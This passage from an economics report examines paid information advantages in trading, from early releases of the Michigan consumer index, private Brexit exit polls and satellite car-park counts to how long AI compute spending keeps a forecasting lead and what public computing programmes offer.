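*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examines trading in S&P 500 futures around 54 of these releases. In the first second of the head start, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with about 87 a second at quiet times. Bad news lowered the price by about 0.10% in that second, and good news raised it by about 0.07%. At least 85% of each move came within the first 200 milliseconds, so a client with the early figures but slow computers had little left to gain. By 9:55:00, ordinary subscribers were trading at a price that already reflected the news.

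The buyers' profits seem to have been modest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, estimated that high-frequency firms made $41,637 from the early figures on 118 shares in 2008 and 2009, and extrapolated this to about $2.5 million for more than 7,000 shares. The larger figure is probably too high, because 97% of the profit came from 40 large companies, which made up a third of the sample but a much smaller part of the whole market. However, the estimate leaves out futures.

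*Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2018) found that trading quickly on economic announcements earned about $50,000 per event in S&P 500 futures and $19,000 in a fund that tracks the index. If a dozen clients had split that combined $69,000 on each month's main Michigan release, each would have received $5,750, slightly less than the $6,025 monthly fee. Clients may also have profited from the more than 1,200 other economic indicators on the same news feed, but much of the value of the two-second head start may have gone to Thomson Reuters and the university.

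Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary investors lost little, because the fast traders dealt mostly with each other and everyone else could stay out of the market for two seconds. That assumes people knew about the early release. According to Parloff, Thomson Reuters disclosed it only through a link in a drop-down menu on its website. Hu and colleagues also found that the early release helped prices settle faster. Once it ended, the futures price kept moving for a few seconds after each announcement, as it did with similar surveys of business managers. It is hard to see who outside the trading firms benefits from saving those few seconds.

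Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, began investigating in 2013 after a whistleblower sued. Federal insider-trading law was little use to him because it requires deception or a broken duty, and Thomson Reuters had paid for the figures honestly. He relied instead on the Martin Act, a New York law that doesn't require proof of intent to defraud. Thomson Reuters said that news companies could legally sell exclusive non-government data to paying clients. It resisted at first but suspended the early release in July. *Thomson Reuters to suspend early peeks at consumer confidence data* (Roush, 2013) quotes a *New York Times* report that the attorney general's office had threatened to act.

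Ordinary subscribers kept their five-minute lead over the public, and Parloff wondered how Schneiderman would explain why a 300-second lead was fair and a 302-second lead was not. Bloomberg took over distribution in January 2015, with a single release at 10:00. Its deal with the university ruled out paid early looks for at least five years, according to Poynter's *Bloomberg deal ends early looks at market-moving consumer survey data* (2014). Thomson Reuters had sold the head start for about six years without competition ending the practice.

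### Exit polls for hedge funds

On 23 June 2016, British voters decided whether to leave the European Union, and banks expected the pound to fall sharply if they voted to leave. Broadcasters usually pay for a large exit poll, which asks people how they have just voted. They decided a reliable one wasn't feasible for the referendum, which made private polls more valuable.

In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Brexit Short* confirmed that five companies had run private exit polls: YouGov, Survation, ICM, BMG and ComRes. It draws on interviews with more than 30 people, nearly all anonymous. At least a dozen hedge funds bought exit polls, and some received new figures every hour while people were still voting. YouGov charged one fund roughly $1 million, much more than other pollsters said they had collected.

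Survation's poll correctly pointed to a vote to leave, according to people who knew the results. YouGov's wrongly put Remain ahead with 52%, but its client could still profit by trading before other investors saw and believed the figures. YouGov announced them on Sky News shortly after voting ended at 10 p.m. Two people familiar with the events told Bloomberg Businessweek that the private poll had let the fund predict this broadcast and its effect on the pound. The pound rose above $1.50 within an hour, then fell to $1.32 by 5:28 the next morning.

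YouGov's founder, Stephan Shakespeare, denied that the company had meant to help clients predict its public polls. He said the fund hadn't known what the Sky poll would say, and that the price reflected the quality and detail of the data. Survation and BMG said they don't comment on confidential client work. ICM confirmed that it had private clients but gave no details, and ComRes declined to comment.

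In the UK, anyone who publishes an exit poll before voting ends can go to prison for up to six months. The ban covers giving results to "any section of the public", and no court had decided whether that includes hedge funds. After its finance chief spoke to lawyers, YouGov concluded that one fund was not a section of the public but that several might be. YouGov therefore had a legal reason to sell its exit poll to a single client, although Survation sold one poll to several clients.

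Some of the funds that bought polling made a lot of money. Rokos Capital Management gained more than $100 million in a day, Brevan Howard made $160 million on 24 June, and Odey Asset Management made about $300 million from Brexit. It is unclear how much of this came from the polls. Odey said it had bought YouGov's polling before the vote but no exit poll, and its founder was a major donor to the Leave side who might have bet against the pound anyway. Hedge funds as a group did badly in the turmoil, so these three are not typical. Still, a $1 million poll would have covered its cost by adding 1% to a $100 million gain. On the other side, an investor who bought $1 million worth of pounds at $1.50 had lost $120,000 by 5:28.

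The funds' advantage shrank as the official results came in. At 12:16 a.m. Sunderland reported that 61% had voted to leave, compared with the roughly 53% that models had predicted, and a minute later the pound fell to $1.43. Researchers at the Swiss Finance Institute later concluded that the pound reached its low at least an hour later than it should have. During that hour, a trader could have profited by better analyzing results that anyone could see. ICM had helped Rokos prepare to do this with a model that predicted the national outcome from the first local counts.

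### Counting cars from space

Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his stores were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling investors daily car counts from satellite images. Access was estimated to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and buyers also had to process the data and build it into their own systems.

Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, tested how much the counts were worth. They had 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores, belonging to 44 large US retailers, from 2011 to 2017. For each retailer they calculated

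fill rate = parked cars / parking spaces

and compared it with the same quarter a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2016, for example, Target's car parks were 26.4% full, down from 26.9%. Across the retailers, changes in the fill rate helped predict sales growth even after the researchers allowed for past sales and share prices.

The test strategy bought shares in the 25% of retailers whose fill rates had improved most and bet against the 25% whose rates had improved least or fallen. Over the three days around each earnings report, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.66% and the second lagged them by 3.10%, a gap of 4.76 percentage points. Fees for borrowing shares barely reduced the gain.

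At that rate, a fund that put $1.6 million on each side every quarter would earn about $300,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay for the images. A fund with $100 million on each side would earn $19 million if its own trades didn't move prices, while a person with $10,000 on each side would earn $1,900. These profits are hypothetical, because the researchers tested the strategy afterwards. But investors borrowed more shares to bet against the weaker retailers in the five trading days before those retailers' reports, which suggests that some were using information like this.

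Individual investors often lost out. They tended to buy shares in the weaker retailers just before the bad news, and their trades predicted the coming results less well once satellite data went on sale. Katona and colleagues had to infer which trades came from individuals, and the usual method misses many of them. Trading also became more expensive, as the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 19% relative to its average.

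Professional investors without the right skills also lost. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, found that fund managers became worse at picking shares in retailers the satellites covered. The decline was greater for managers who relied on industry knowledge or being close to the company, and these managers reduced their holdings in the covered retailers. *Is Information Risk Priced?* used cloud cover to measure the risk of trading against people with better images, and found that retailers with more of this risk had higher returns later. Investors may have demanded compensation for that risk, which would make raising money more expensive for those retailers.

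Katona and colleagues found that, on average, the satellite buyers' trades did not make share prices detectably more accurate before each company report. Most of the price movement still came when the company announced its results. They found a gradual improvement in later years as more investors used such data.

### More subscribers, smaller profits

A simple model shows how a signal can lose value as more funds buy it. Suppose several funds learn that a share is worth $5 more than its price, and every 100,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. They all trade at the same final price, and each fund buys the amount that earns it the most given what the others buy. With N funds,

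profit per fund = $2,500,000 / (N + 1)²

| Funds with the signal | Price rise | Profit per fund | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $625,000 | $625,000 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $278,000 | $556,000 |
| 5 | $4.17 | $69,000 | $347,000 |
| 10 | $4.55 | $21,000 | $207,000 |
| 100 | $4.95 | $245 | $25,000 |

A single fund stops buying once it has closed half the gap between the market price and the shares' true value, because buying more would raise the price it pays for all its shares. Ten funds together close 91% of the gap.

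The last column is also the most that a seller could charge all its subscribers combined. In this model, the seller earns most by selling to one buyer, as YouGov did. Selling to a dozen clients, as Thomson Reuters did, or to more, as the satellite companies did, makes sense if one fund can't or won't bet enough to use the whole opportunity, or if each buyer combines the data with different information.

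Real signals seem to decay more slowly than the table suggests. Quartz noted that satellite data still offered a profitable opportunity after eight years, though it expected the advantage to fade as new companies brought prices down. The data-industry analyst Bruce-Smythe likewise writes in *Do well-adopted datasets suffer from alpha decay?* that more users can dilute a dataset's advantage. The gradual improvement in retailers' share prices fits this account. But measuring the decay directly would require records of how many funds subscribed each year, which sellers have little reason to publish. Katona and colleagues also found that combining data from two satellite companies supported an even more profitable strategy, so a fund may be able to slow the decline by buying a second source.

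### Cheap reasoning and private data

AI developers have much less reason to limit how many customers they sell to. A model that one company uses to write software is just as useful to the next, so the developer earns more by selling to both. Traders are a small part of this market, and they can mostly rent the same models as others at published prices. When a firm's rivals can cheaply buy the same analysis, it needs private data they lack to gain an advantage.

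It doesn't follow that all private data becomes more valuable. What a dataset is worth to a forecaster depends on how much error it removes:

value of the data = error without it − error with it

Better reasoning can reduce forecasting errors both with and without purchased data, so it can make the data more or less useful. Suppose a fund's forecasts of a retailer's sales have an average squared error of 16 using public information and 12 using satellite images as well, so the images reduce the error by 4. If AI helps the fund interpret the images properly, the errors might fall to 12 and 4, and the images would reduce the error by 8. But if AI can infer much the same information from customer reviews and job advertisements, the errors might fall to 5 and 4, and the images would reduce the error by only 1.

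Cheap reasoning could make some data less valuable, including the Michigan index. The index is a single number, so a trader needs hardly any analysis to use it. Seeing it early is profitable because it often differs from what the market expects, and economists' forecasts typically missed it by nearly 4 points. If AI forecasts halved that miss and traders built them into prices beforehand, the price would jump about half as far when the index came out. In the model above, profit is proportional to the square of the jump, so early access would lose about three-quarters of its value.

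Raw polling data supports the claim better. Some hedge funds had more advanced models than the pollsters and used details such as regional turnout to learn more from a poll than its headline figure showed. Public information left a lot of uncertainty about the referendum, so better analysis probably made the private data more useful.

With satellite images, the answer depends on who owns them. Computer vision turned pictures of car parks into a trading signal, but many analysts and mutual fund managers stayed away, partly because the data was hard to use. Cheaper AI analysis would remove some of that difficulty, so the sellers would gain customers and existing subscribers would face more competition. In the table above, going from two funds to ten cuts each fund's profit by 93%.

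The claim is therefore most convincing for records that a company creates itself and doesn't sell, such as customer complaints or the subscriber figures in the example from FutureSearch's manual. Even these records lose value if an outsider can infer the same facts from public evidence. Satellite images eroded the advantage of the managers in Bonelli and Foucault's study, even though those managers had spent years learning about retailers.

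The Kickstarter study by Csaszar and colleagues couldn't test whether extra computing makes private data more valuable, because nobody in it had private data. A company could test this by running one forecasting agent on its past decisions, with and without its private records, at low and high reasoning effort. If the records improved accuracy more at high effort, extra computing would be making them more valuable.

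## AI developers and trading firms: who keeps a bought lead

Even when everybody has the same data, a rich firm can spend more than its rivals on computing. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this would end a period of unusual equality. Everyone who used a model got much the same quality while developers improved their models mainly through training, but when quality depends on test-time compute, customers who pay more get better answers. Ord noted that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most test-time compute.

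Staying at the front also gets more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. At that rate, a firm that spent $100,000 one year putting questions to the best model would have to spend $300,000 to $1.8 million to put the same questions to the next year's best model. With spending held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, improved only about half as fast.

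Ord also suggested that the change could help smaller AI developers. Training is a large fixed cost, which favours a few developers with many customers. If more of the cost comes from answering each question, a developer's size matters less. This would help small developers more than small customers, who still have to pay for every answer.

### Trading firms' own computing

Some trading firms now buy computing on a scale that few companies outside the technology industry could justify. In January 2025 XTX Markets (2025), a London trading firm with about 250 employees, announced plans to spend more than €1 billion on five data centres in Kajaani, Finland. It already had more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and had outgrown the computing it could lease. XTX forecasts the prices of over 50,000 shares, currencies and other instruments, and trades more than $250 billion a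 day.

The first data centre had opened by late November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026). XTX had spent more than €400 million by then and expected to open the second and third buildings in 2027 and 2028.

Jane Street has committed even more. In April, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Jane Street would spend about $6 billion on its AI cloud and invest $1 billion in the company. The Next Web (2026) reported that Jane Street was already running tens of thousands of high-end GPUs. According to ServerNews, Jane Street will also pay Crusoe, another cloud company, about $13 billion over five years, or about $2.6 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

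A trading firm can spread costs like these over a large volume of trades. Suppose better forecasts earned XTX an extra $1 for every $100,000 it traded. On $250 billion a day, that would be $2.5 million a day, or $625 million over 250 trading days. The €1 billion plan would pay for itself in about two years, excluding running costs. A firm that traded $250 million a day would make $625,000 a year from the same improvement, so it couldn't justify building even one of the data centres.

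This only works in markets where a firm can trade a lot without moving the price. In the earlier prediction-market example, a trader with a correct forecast could make at most $80, however much money she had.

These deals are weaker evidence about test-time compute. XTX calls its machines a research cluster, which suggests much of the computing goes into training models rather than running them longer on each forecast. The spending also doesn't prove that computing made the firms successful, because a firm that is already very profitable can afford more GPUs.

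The firms may also compete away much of the benefit. In January 2025 XTX described its computing as unrivalled in the trading industry, and Jane Street has since committed about $19 billion to two suppliers. In the model of the race for trading speed, a higher cost of competing drove some firms out but left the rest with no extra profit. Spending on computing could have the same result if the firms use it to reach the same forecasts.

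Cheaper computing may also help large companies that never buy a forecast. In *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (2018), the economists Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp note that large firms have produced more data because they do more business and often have longer histories. Faster computers let investors analyse more of this data, which makes them less uncertain about large firms and willing to accept a lower return for funding them. These firms can then invest more and grow further.

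Suppose investors want an 8% return from both a large company and a small one. If better analysis lowers the required return to 7.5% for the large company only, that company can profitably build a factory that returns 7.7%, but the small one can't. This theory applies when investors in general become better informed. When only some investors had satellite images of retailers' car parks, trading in those retailers' shares became more expensive, so private data may instead raise the return investors require.

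### The falling price of the same answer

The best argument against a lasting lead is that good answers quickly get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Epoch AI found an example in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two thirds.

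In September 2026, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reported an even faster fall in price, of about 13 times a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares two OpenAI models that could both score 75% on GPQA Diamond. The first, from January 2025, cost about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, released less than 18 months later, cost $0.0004.

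Prices fall fastest for performance that has only just become possible. Roodman and Bye estimate that they initially fall by a factor of 75 a year, slowing to a factor of 4.7 after two years. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. A firm that pays this premium for a better forecast therefore buys just before the price falls fastest.

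Other researchers have found much slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token falls 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the fall at about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data also did not establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, though they covered only a few of the models that had set the lowest prices in Roodman's study.

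Zhu estimates how prices relate to capability across the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a particular score. A rival trying to match a leader's forecasts can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, so Roodman's method suits this question better.

But the cheapest model with a given benchmark score may be worse at other work. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate the answers of larger ones. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Some models may also have seen the test questions in training. When Zhu removed six benchmarks with signs of this, the estimated price fell much more slowly under two of the three statistical methods. None of Roodman's five benchmarks covers forecasting. A price decline by a factor of 5 to 10 a year therefore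 seems a reasonable working estimate, but the true figure for forecasts could be well outside that range.

A rival also has to switch models to get most of these savings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the list prices of existing models fell only 14% a year on average, and rose about 11% in an index that gave more weight to heavily used models. A bank that has to test every new model for six months gets the saving six months later than a hobbyist who switches to a cheaper model the day it comes out.

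### What ten times the budget buys

Spending more on a question can buy a better answer now, but the same answer soon gets cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* discusses the tension between these two trends. Together they determine how long a bought lead lasts. Suppose a leader spends R times as much per question as its rival, and the price of any given quality falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the leader's original answer costs 1/gᵗ of what it did at first. The rival, on an unchanged budget, can afford it when gᵗ = R, so

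t = ln R / ln g

If the leader spends $50 a question and the rival spends $5, R is 10. The lead then lasts 1.4 years at g = 5 and one year at g = 10.

| Estimate of the price decline | g | Lead from twice the budget | Lead from 10 times the budget | Lead from 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13 | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10 | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
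| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5 | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4 | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Zhu | 1.7 | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |

The lead grows with the logarithm of spending, so a much bigger budget makes it only slightly longer. At g = 5, a firm that already spends ten times as much as its rival gains only about five more months by doubling its spending.

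The formula is a rough guide at best. In July 2026 OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, its flagship model from eleven weeks earlier. With R = 5 and g = 13, the formula gives a rival a wait of about 33 weeks for the same quality. Yet *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. But Luna lost on 14 of all 23 tests and did much worse at recalling information from long documents (41% against 82%). That could be a serious weakness in a forecasting agent that has to remember what it read on dozens of web pages.

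The formula also gives only the length of a lead, not its size, which may be very small. In the earlier example of averaging repeated runs, raising the budget from $10 to $100 a question improved the Brier score by only 0.001. At g = 10, a rival would wait a year to buy the same improvement for $10, but would lose very little in the meantime.

A leader can keep its lead by continuing to outspend its rival. If it always spends ten times as much and g stays at 10, it will stay about a year ahead. But once extra computing no longer improves the forecasts, the rival catches up and the leader is paying ten times as much for the same accuracy.

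### Models that are not for sale

The formula assumes that anyone with enough money can buy the leader's quality straight away. That assumption fails when the leader has a better model and doesn't sell it. A rival can sometimes make up for a weaker model by using many more tokens, but Ord notes that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of extra computing can raise. The rival then has to wait for a better model:

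wait = time until a good enough model goes on sale + ln R / ln g

If a developer keeps a model private for six months and then sells it, a rival with the same budget waits six months to match the developer's answers. At g = 10, a rival with a tenth of the budget waits a year and a half. Spending more would not shorten the first six months for either rival.

AI developers already use such models for important work. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a model that its customers couldn't rent. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

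The companies gave up part of this lead. They told the US government before the public, but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies used the early knowledge to protect themselves by moving up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

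Knowledge like this could be worth a lot to a thief, a spy or a speculator. Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), so anyone who knew about the announcement in advance could have bet on the fall. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, so neither could have counted on being the only one to know. And now that the public knows weaknesses exist, other researchers have more reason to look for them.

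Outsiders may not know how far ahead a private model is. Ord points out that the EU's AI Act requires oversight of a powerful model only when its developer places it on the EU market. A developer that only uses the model internally can avoid that oversight indefinitely.

A developer can also use test-time compute to build its next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Two copies of an initially untrained model played 25,000 games, and before each move a search program ran the model thousands of times. The researchers then trained the model to predict the search's chosen moves and the winner of each game. The improved model made the next round of searches better, and so on.

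After 40 days, the system was rated 5,185, while the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Without any search, the final model was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Training had taught it much of what it previously needed a large search to find, and using that skill took very little computation.

If this worked for forecasting, a developer's spending on hard questions would also make its later forecasts cheaper and better, while a customer spending the same amount would get only the answers. But most forecasts take weeks or years to resolve, whereas a game of Go quickly produces a clear winner. Old questions can speed up the training, but their outcomes may leak to the model. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no AI developer was known to have used the full process successfully on language models.

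Open-weight models limit how long a rival has to wait to catch up. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models often gave the best value at low and middling prices, while closed models had most of the top scores. Open models may be further behind the models that developers haven't released.

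Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people overestimate the threat open models pose to the leading developers, because those developers are also cutting the price of a given level of performance. Cheap closed models are just as useful as open ones to a rival that only wants good forecasts. Hobbyists took seven of the top ten places among makers in the spring Metaculus tournament, mostly with models anyone could rent.

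Many customers still seem willing to pay for a model that is a few months ahead. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of that difference may reflect trust, customer support or access to markets.

Stewart also reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rival using DeepSeek could therefore run it roughly 30 to 60 times for each run of the stronger Claude model on the same chips. That might be enough to win on a maths problem with a perfect checker, but averaging many runs of a forecast would not remove any mistakes they share.

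### When a short lead is enough

A one-year lead is longer than the period many forecasts cover. If the question is whether a merger will close by March, a rival that can't afford the same forecast until the following December is too late. The leader keeps its whole advantage on that question, provided the extra spending improved the forecast. The leader can use the formula to calculate how long it will keep having this advantage on such questions.

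*From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects falling costs to make today's best AI abilities cheap and widely available. It makes an exception for uses that strictly require the strongest models, such as adversarial situations. A hospital predicting how many beds it will need benefits from last year's best model at a tenth of the price, even if another hospital has a better one. But some business rivalries are adversarial. In an auction for an oil field, a bidder with last year's model may win mainly when it has overestimated the field's value.

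A short lead can also have lasting effects when its holder uses it to do something others can't undo. Suppose a shipping company learns that a new route will probably open, and buys the only suitable harbour site for $50 million. Fourteen months later its rivals can afford the same forecast, and the site is worth $80 million. The company keeps the $30 million gain, even though its forecasts are no longer better than theirs. If it had used the forecast only to set weekly freight prices, its advantage would have ended when its rivals caught up.

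Acting early on an irreversible decision doesn't always help. If there are ten suitable harbour sites, the rivals can buy their own a year later, and the first company may have spent that year paying for an empty dock. The rivals can also learn from its mistakes.

Profits from a short lead can compound too. Suppose a trading firm has ten times its rival's capital, and both spend the same share of their capital on computing. At g = 5, the firm is 1.4 years ahead. If better forecasts make the ratio between their capital grow by 20% a year, the firm will have about 13 times its rival's capital after 1.4 years, but its lead will have grown by only about eight weeks, to about 1.6 years. To extend its lead faster, the firm would need to use the money to get something its rival can't buy, such as better data or a private model.

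### Which incumbents benefit

Developers of the leading AI models have the strongest advantage, because they can use a model before anyone else and decide when to sell it. They sell mainly because customers pay so much. Stewart puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. A developer that kept its best model for its own trading would have to earn more that way than it gave up in sales, and a rival might release an equally good model in the meantime. There seems to be little public evidence that any leading developer has tried this.

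Using test-time compute for trading also takes it away from customers. Ord calculates that if each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A developer short of chips would therefore most likely save its private model for a few very valuable questions.

Large trading firms can benefit even if their language models are no better than everyone else's, because they trade in markets big enough to profit from tiny improvements and have data and specialised models that a rival can't rent. XTX moved 717 petabytes of data to its first Finnish data centre, ServerNews reports. Much of that data may be available to other firms, but a newcomer would have to collect it, clean it and learn to use it. There is better evidence that such firms can keep a lead based on speed than one based on computing, because the Swedish study of high-frequency traders followed the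 same firms over time, while the biggest computing deals are less than a year old.

An ordinary large company that rents the same models as its rivals has a much weaker advantage. Suppose a manufacturer and a smaller competitor each buy 1,000 forecasts a year, and the manufacturer spends $100 on each while the competitor spends $10. If both use similar scaffolds and public information, the manufacturer pays an extra $90,000 a year for forecasts that are hardly any better. It would probably gain more by spending that money on its own customer records.

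## Public computing programmes

If rich firms forecast better because they can buy more computing, governments could narrow the gap by providing computing to others. Several already offer researchers, small firms and public bodies free or subsidised time on AI chips. They set up these programmes to support science and domestic AI companies, but a ministry or charity might hope to use one to match a large company's forecasts.

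### What the programmes offer

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. NAIRR matches applicants with time on existing academic and federal computers and with services donated by companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally funded machines. Their most powerful Nvidia chips, H100s and a closely related model, total 1,360. NSF has also awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*), but that money pays for coordination and support rather than chips.

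Universities, non-profits, federal, state and local agencies, and small firms with federal grants can apply to use NAIRR, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF). Projects can run models as well as train them, and the donated services have included access to Claude and OpenAI's models. But each project must involve AI research or teaching, finish within 12 months and make its results public. A state agency could therefore use NAIRR to study how well AI predicts demand for hospital beds, but not to produce confidential forecasts year after year.

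The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of a few large machines, the biggest of which, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts spending on Isambard-AI and a Cambridge machine at about £350 million by 2030, with another £1 billion promised to help expand AIRR twentyfold. Small firms can get up to 20,000 GPU hours (one chip running for one hour), and first-time users up to 10,000. All access routes are limited to research and development, so a firm could test a forecasting agent on Isambard-AI, but running it every week to guide the business would probably not qualify.

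The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans a £750 million addition for research that involves running models and agents on a large scale. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets aside £400 million of this for specialised hardware, mostly inference chips. The first part should open in early 2028.

The EU has 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies and researchers. EuroHPC JU buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries. According to its *FAQs*, users get free computing time "for innovation purposes", and public authorities can apply through a science route. Axner (2026) lists running and deploying models among the uses of the factories' cloud services.

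The EU also wants up to seven much larger gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and the other three at least 100,000, according to Holland High Tech. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The gigafactories would offer training and inference to public and private users. None exists yet. The bidding deadline was originally 12 November. It is now 30 December for one group of bids, and EuroHPC JU (2026) moved it to 4 February 2027 for the other so that member states could finish their budgets.

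California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provided for a group to design a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but did not fund its construction. India's government approved about $1.25 billion for AI in 2024, and by late 2025 it was offering start-ups, researchers and public bodies some 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised price of less than $1 an hour. Private cloud companies own the chips, which can run models as well as train them.

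### One trading firm against a national programme

Isambard-AI is small compared with what some companies own. The trading firm XTX Markets had more than 25,000 GPUs in January 2025:

25,000 / 5,448 ≈ 4.6

XTX therefore has more than four times as many chips as the UK's biggest public AI computer, although some of XTX's may be less powerful.

The £750 million system won't necessarily close the gap. DSIT expects it to need up to 10 megawatts of power in early 2028 and 20 to 30 megawatts by the 2029–30 financial year. XTX's first Finnish data centre has a capacity of 22.5 megawatts, according to ServerNews. The first phase of the British system would therefore have at most

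10 / 22.5 ≈ 44%

of the power of a building that XTX opened more than a year earlier. Power is only a rough guide to computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. But the budget for the whole British system is also only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

This gap matters to a university that wants to train a leading model, but forecasting needs far less compute. If each forecast uses the equivalent of one GPU for half an hour, 10,000 forecasts take 5,000 GPU hours, half the maximum AIRR grant for a first-time user. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU hours in a year of running continuously (5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours), so the forecasts would use about 0.01% of its annual capacity.

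### The cost of 10,000 forecasts

An organisation could use 10,000 forecasts a year to update its predictions on about 190 questions every week. The table below uses prices from earlier examples in this report: about $1 for one run of a leading model, $3 for a run at high effort and $8 for the forecast that Alexander bought. It also assumes that someone earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes reading each forecast.

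| Price per forecast | Cost of forecasts | Cost of reading them | Total | Share spent on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | 9% |
| $3 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 | 23% |
| $8 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 | 44% |

Free computing would save the organisation less than a quarter of the total if each forecast cost $3. If staff read only the 10% of updates that changed most, reading would cost $10,000 and the forecasts would become the larger expense, but the total would fall to $40,000. That is a large sum for a small charity, but less than many ministries pay one junior employee.

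A lot more computing probably wouldn't improve the forecasts much, so the proposal does poorly on response. In the earlier example, a ministry that averages eight $1 runs per question already gets nearly all the benefit.

A ministry may get a worse forecast from a free public machine than from a commercial model. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but don't let customers download them, so a university computer has to run an open-weight model, which is usually weaker. For a ministry without secret data, $3 spent on the best commercial model could easily be worth more than a free hour on Isambard-AI.

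A public computing programme isn't supposed to give one applicant an exclusive advantage over another. It could still reduce a rich firm's lead, but only the part that comes from computing. XTX would still have its trading data, and AI developers would still have their unreleased models. Small firms that all received the same grant would gain no advantage over each other.

Ministries and charities can benefit from a forecast even when everyone else has it. If a health ministry expects a bad flu season, it can recruit temporary nurses early, and it loses little if a neighbouring country does the same. But it needs someone with the authority and money to recruit them. A forecast of a 70% chance of a bad season doesn't help if it arrives after the ministry has fixed its winter budget. An extra official who can act on forecasts may therefore be more useful than a grant of GPU hours.

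A small firm can add a few of its own figures to the question at no cost, as in FutureSearch's subscriber example, and this may help more than extra computing. Some ministries hold tax or hospital records that could also improve a forecast, but the law may stop them from sending those records to a commercial service.

### Reasons to build public machines anyway

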